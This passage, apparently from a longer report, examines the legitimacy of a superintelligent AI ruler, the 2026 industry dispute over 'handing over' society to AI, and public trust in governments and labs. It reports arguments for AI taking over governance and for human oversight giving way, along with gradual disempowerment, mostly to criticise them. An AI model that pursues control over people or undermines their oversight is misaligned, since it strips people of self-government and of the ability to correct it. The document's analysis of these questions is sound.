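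Defenders of an AI ruler might answer that knowing best gives it the right to rule, an inference the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what a patient should eat without having any right to control the patient's diet. A better defence comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People don't need to understand its reasoning, only to check its record, much as passengers trust an airline. Rost replies that Raz limited this to cases where people can still judge the results. If an AI reorganises the economy to prevent a disaster forty years away, people may never be able to tell whether the disaster was coming.

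Rost tests a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements and finds serious failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by keeping the AI within its remit and making the arrangement hold up under stress. Rost thinks political philosophers need new theory to address the other two requirements, which are giving citizens reasons they can follow and avoiding domination. The safeguards would also tend to fail together, because each depends on people being able to oversee the AI.

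This conclusion depends on how large the gap in ability is. Some opponents of concentrated power propose giving courts and legislatures capable AI of their own, which might let them contest decisions that no unaided person could follow. They would then need to be sure that their own AI acted in their interests.

### When avoiding catastrophe outweighs consent

The usual reply is that domination is bad but extinction is worse. Bostrom argues this way in his vulnerable world hypothesis, where he describes powers that a tyrant could abuse but that might be necessary for survival.

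Numbers show how far the reply goes. Let a good future in which people govern themselves be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and life under the kind ruler v. Suppose the ruler brings a 5% risk of catastrophe and self-government a 15% risk. Self-government is the better choice if

0.85 > 0.95 × v,

which means that v must be below about 0.89. Someone who thinks life under the ruler is nearly as good, at 0.95, should accept it. Someone who puts it at 0.7 should refuse, although they agree about both risks. But if self-government carried a 60% risk, the threshold would fall to about 0.42 and both of them should accept the ruler.

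Some people reject this reasoning because they think good results cannot make up for a lack of consent. That position is hard to defend when the alternative is a catastrophe, since the people killed would lose self-government too. It is much stronger against permanent rule, because an emergency can justify emergency powers but does not justify keeping them once the danger has passed. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that such powers tend to become normal and to expand.

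### The labs and public consent

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of imposing extremely dangerous technology on people without their consent, while claiming to respect democracy. Someone who buys a ChatGPT subscription gives consent of a sort, but they cannot consent for a neighbour who has never used the product and would also die if the technology caused a catastrophe.

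O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion, though he takes nearly the opposite view of the danger. He considers superintelligence theoretical and thinks talk of it lets the heads of the labs pose as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires a lot of capital, little regulation and few decision-makers. Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. He is right that the role suits the companies, but this doesn't affect whether the danger is real, and many people who warn about it have no company to protect.

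Consent is harder to define. Rost notes that more than 133,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban until there is scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". If buy-in meant unanimity, one person could keep the ban in place. If it meant a vote in Congress, Americans would be deciding for the rest of the world. A ban also affects people who never agreed to it, including patients who might have lived if AI had produced a cure sooner. Still, a company that has asked nobody has a weaker claim to consent than a legislature that has asked some of the people affected.

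### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

Discussion of the kind ruler moved beyond philosophy in October 2026, when Dean Ball, then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard. He described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people held this view because they thought the outcome inevitable, not necessarily because they approved of it. He told the audience that he despised it. On 18 November OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

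Ball cited the labour market as evidence against inevitability. A believer in the silent consensus who had been told five or ten years ago about today's AI would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts about speed, but a weaker reason to think people will stay in charge once AI can run companies and governments better than they can, as Ball says most researchers expect it will.

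Some people approve of handing control to an AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting many of them after moving to San Francisco, and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's case for handover. Alexander imagines a godlike AI that "we" are satisfied is fully aligned, and asks why people should not simply tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo wonders how anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed.

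A worldwide vote to hand over power would answer her second question only at the time of the vote. If people could not take the power back, their grandchildren would live under a ruler they had not chosen. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that freedom does not include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom meant to justify it.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Three days later, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. Mills's sources said some employees there agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Earlier that month, Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the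 future. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on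 Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him accusing unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

Amodei's past statements mostly fit his distinction. In February he said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would direct human researchers. Both remarks are about kinds of work. His 2024 essay comes closer to governance. It mentions an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward people for, but only as one possibility.

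Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial that he supports handover consistent with his other public statements. Mowshowitz also notes that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, has disavowed the silent consensus. None of this shows how many of Anthropic's employees favour handover. Mills's sources are anonymous, and OpenAI and Meta gain if the public believes Anthropic wants machines in charge.

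The leaders disagree very little, at least in public. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither man has explained where a task ends and governance begins. A tax office might first let AI pick which returns to check, then let it set the penalties, and a few years later ask it to draft the tax code. The AI would be governing by then, even though each step gave it a task it did better than the staff.

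Mowshowitz concludes that no lab has a stable alternative to handover, and that the only way to avoid it without doing something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. Altman attempts an alternative by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed people. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes aligned AIs can help people monitor other AIs and keep dangerous ones below a certain level. According to Mowshowitz, even Barak thinks developers will lose control on their present path.

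### Why handover cuts across polarity

Handover and polarity can vary separately.

| | People take the important decisions | AI systems take them |
|---|---|---|
| One power | An elected world government, or a dictator with obedient AI | A single AI that arranges the world as it sees fit |
| Many powers | Rival states whose leaders use AI as an adviser | Competing companies and states that AI systems run |

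Parekh responds to the worry about handing control to AIs by contrasting one or two ruling AIs with billions of AIs that work for eight billion people. The second would be better for anyone who fears a single ruler, but having many AIs does not guarantee that they keep working for people. Ball conceded at Harvard that if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go. That outcome belongs in the bottom right of the table, where competition pushes people aside much as Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

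People who agree about polarity can therefore disagree about handover. Someone who wants a single authority for safety may insist that elected humans run it. A decentralist may be content with thousands of AI-run firms, as long as none dominates. The dictator in the top left box has kept human control only in the narrow sense that a human is in control, so slogans about "human control" will not reassure anyone whose main fear is other people.

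### The same powers in a rival's hands

Suppose the US government obtains an AI that can read any message and disarm any army. An American who accepts this can examine why by imagining the Chinese government with the same powers, and a Chinese reader can do the reverse. Someone who would accept one government having these powers but not the other is relying on trust in a particular government.

It can be reasonable to trust one government more than another, because independent courts and a free press give people some grounds for trust that a government without them does not offer. But the powers that AI gives a government would outlast the officials who first held them, so an American would also have to trust every later president. Trusting someone's intentions is also different from trusting their competence. Yudkowsky gave up on building a safe AI before others built an unsafe one because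 he doubted that anyone knew how, and better-intentioned developers would not have changed his mind.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, applies a version of this test to the labs. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the idea that employees who think their company is recklessly building a world-ending technology should quit and tell the press and governments. Alexander opposes it because he wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the good companies race ahead, use their lead to make AI safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Buterin compares this with an openly jingoistic post by an American entrepreneur and concludes that both amount to the same plan: AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should get there first.

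Buterin's comparison shows that anyone who believes in their own good intentions can make the argument, including the people it is meant to stop. It does not show that they are all equally trustworthy. If somebody is going to build superintelligence regardless, it still matters who does, and Alexander could fairly ask what Buterin would prefer in that case.

Polls give some idea of whom the public trusts with AI, though they measure trust to regulate it or develop it responsibly, not to control it alone. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 55% had some or a lot of trust in their own country, 53% in the EU, 37% in the United States and 27% in China. The EU did well although it has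 none of the leading labs, perhaps because people were judging it as a regulator.

Americans were divided about their own country, with 44% trusting it to regulate AI and 47% not. A few months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats, so many people's trust in the government evidently depends on who is running it. In an earlier Pew survey, of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

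These surveys are old for this subject because they predate the first attacks by OpenAI's agents. Newer polls cover other questions. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from 2026 in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, but people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills and have no opinion on who should control superintelligence. A University of Southern California survey released in November found broad support for more oversight, but that finding doesn't show who people think should provide it.

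### How changes in trust move people

People seldom say they changed sides because they lost trust, so much of the evidence comes from the timing of their shifts. The clearest case is distrust of the labs. It has repeatedly led people in the industry to start new labs, first OpenAI and later xAI. It also moved two people outside the industry, Ackerman towards nationalisation and Ball towards open weights. Ball now works for one of the companies whose power he feared, but he still says that people should keep control.

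Some of those who once relied on the American government now trust it less. After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, Amodei proposed legal limits on the government's use of AI weapons. He still wants democracies to lead in AI, but he now shares much of the reasoning of those who oppose concentrated power. Carney, appealing to middle powers at Davos, asked America's allies to stop assuming that they could depend on Washington. The June 2026 order barring foreigners from Anthropic's best models gave them a practical reason to agree.

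Many foreign developers have come to rely on Chinese open-weight models, but this doesn't show that they trust Beijing, since a company can use a downloaded model without doing so. American hawks have not become more trusting either. Amodei began to favor seeking China's cooperation because he feared AI more, not because he trusted Beijing more. An agreement that inspectors can check requires much less trust than letting a rival hold the technology alone.
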